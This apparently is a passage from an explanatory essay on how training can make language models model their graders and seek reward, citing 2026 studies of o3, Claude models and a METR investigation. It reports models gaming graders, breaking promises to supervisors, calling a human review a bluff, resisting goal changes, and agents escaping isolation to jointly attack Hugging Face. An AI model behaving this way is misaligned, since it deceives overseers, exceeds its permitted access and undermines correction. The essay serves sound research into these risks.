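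Learning to cheat can also affect how a model behaves in other situations. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models became clearly more misaligned in other tests only if they had learned to cheat. When the experimenters described cheating as acceptable during training, the models that cheated scored about as well on those tests as models that never had. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, in which training on open cheating also made models behave worse on unfamiliar prompts.

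So the effects of a reward depend partly on what the learner takes the rewarded behaviour to mean. This may have been true of the patients too. A patient who saw the button as medicine might have learned something different from the current than one who saw it as a forbidden thrill, but nobody compared such patients.

### Modelling the grader

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) follows a model's written reasoning over the course of its training. The model was an early version of OpenAI's o3, which reasons in writing before it answers, and it had not yet had any safety training. As reinforcement learning continued, the model wrote more and more about how its work might be graded or monitored, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming. This happened in tests of ability and in tests of good behaviour. In at least one test,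 the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

Throughout this period, the model was learning to reason about its grader, but it very rarely cheated successfully in the training tasks.

Later training, including safety training, changed the habit unevenly. In a test with an impossible programming task, the share of answers with such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In another, which tempted the model to falsify records, the share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the larger drop means the model had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

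*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* objects that any capable model will reason about where its input comes from. On this view, a model that mentions a grader may only be making sense of its situation, just as a patient who wonders what the doctor is measuring isn't necessarily trying to please the doctor. One way to deal with this is to sort the reasoning more finely, as in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), where a second model records separately whether the reasoning mentions a grader, whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer, and whether it expresses suspicion of a test.

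Højmark and colleagues tested whether beliefs about the grader change what a model does. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they couldn't finish without a certain tool, but the copies had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

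| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished, rather than honesty, roughly doubled the early model's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late model's odds by about 68. Before reading any documents, the late model broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, so most of the difference comes from it keeping its promise more often when it believed the grader wanted honesty.

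Højmark and colleagues also tested o3 at four stages of its training on harmless choices of programming style. The grader's preferred style conflicted with the one favoured by users or OpenAI's leadership, or required by an invented European law. As training progressed, the models sided with the grader more often, while their preferences among the other three changed little. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two. Training a different model to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In a third model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

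These results suggest that the models differ from people. On Byrnes's account, hearsay barely affects human desires, but the copies of o3 changed their behavior after only reading about what the grader rewarded, without then being rewarded for breaking promises. Earlier training had apparently given the late model a general tendency to do whatever it believed would be rewarded, so a new belief could change its behavior straight away. If so, a person's lack of interest before the first press is poor evidence about such a model.

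Højmark and colleagues describe similar signs in newer models. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when it never mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so modelling the grader had evidently been helping it score well.

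In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on AI agents that should have been isolated from one another. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

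Many of these agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, so honest work could not earn any reward, as when A is 0 in the calculation. They also believed that the grader would check how they had reached their answers, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added that check. The agents were responding to partly wrong beliefs about the grader rather than to anything the real grader had rewarded.

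The incident is strong evidence that agents can model a grader and go to great lengths to defeat it, but weaker evidence that they wanted the score for its own sake. Some agents risked failing their own task by joining experiments to get information for the group, which is odd behaviour for a learner that wants only its own reward. However, some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. The investigators also had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their account of the agents' motives is therefore less certain than their account of what the agents did.

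### Wanting reward for its own sake

Turner's test offers a choice between the task without reward and reward without the task. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes close to it. For example, a user asks the model for an odd number, while a stray line of data in the prompt suggests that a grader rewards even ones. The model can do what the user asked or what seems to earn the reward, but not both.

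The late version of o3, before safety training, followed the hint more often than the early version or the finished product. It did so when the hint was labelled "reward", "score" or "grade", but not when the label was negative, such as "cost". This makes it less likely that the model was just obeying any stray instruction. It sometimes followed the hint even when told that this would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning if it did. When told about the review, it often persuaded itself that the threat was a bluff.

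This is the best evidence so far that training can produce something like Turner's reward optimizer, but it isn't conclusive. The model's choices depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, whereas a reward optimizer would choose reward reliably. The model may also have treated the hint as a clue to what the user really wanted, since puzzle writers sometimes hide instructions in odd places. And the task was trivial, so the model gave up almost nothing by ignoring the task, while the office worker gives up a pizza.

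People also disagree about why a model makes such choices. One commenter argued that only a model that cares about its reward on the present task would fall for such an obvious lure, because a model with secret long-term plans would avoid giving itself away. The experimenter replied that a model with long-term plans might correctly judge that nobody would retrain it heavily over a trick with numbers. He thinks we can't yet tell what kind of reward seeker this model is. Højmark and colleagues don't claim to know either. Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

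The man with narcolepsy raises the same difficulty, since he could have pressed his septal button for the feeling or to stay awake. Researchers could have tested this by giving him another treatment that kept him awake and seeing whether he kept pressing. The equivalent for a model would be to convince it that a high score could no longer protect its goals or gain it any influence, and see whether it still followed the grader. This experiment looks feasible, because researchers can already implant beliefs about graders with invented documents. But *Shallow Beliefs* gives reason for caution about this method, because its documents made the model say that cheating was compatible with good behaviour, even under hostile questioning, but did not prevent the wider misalignment that came with cheating.
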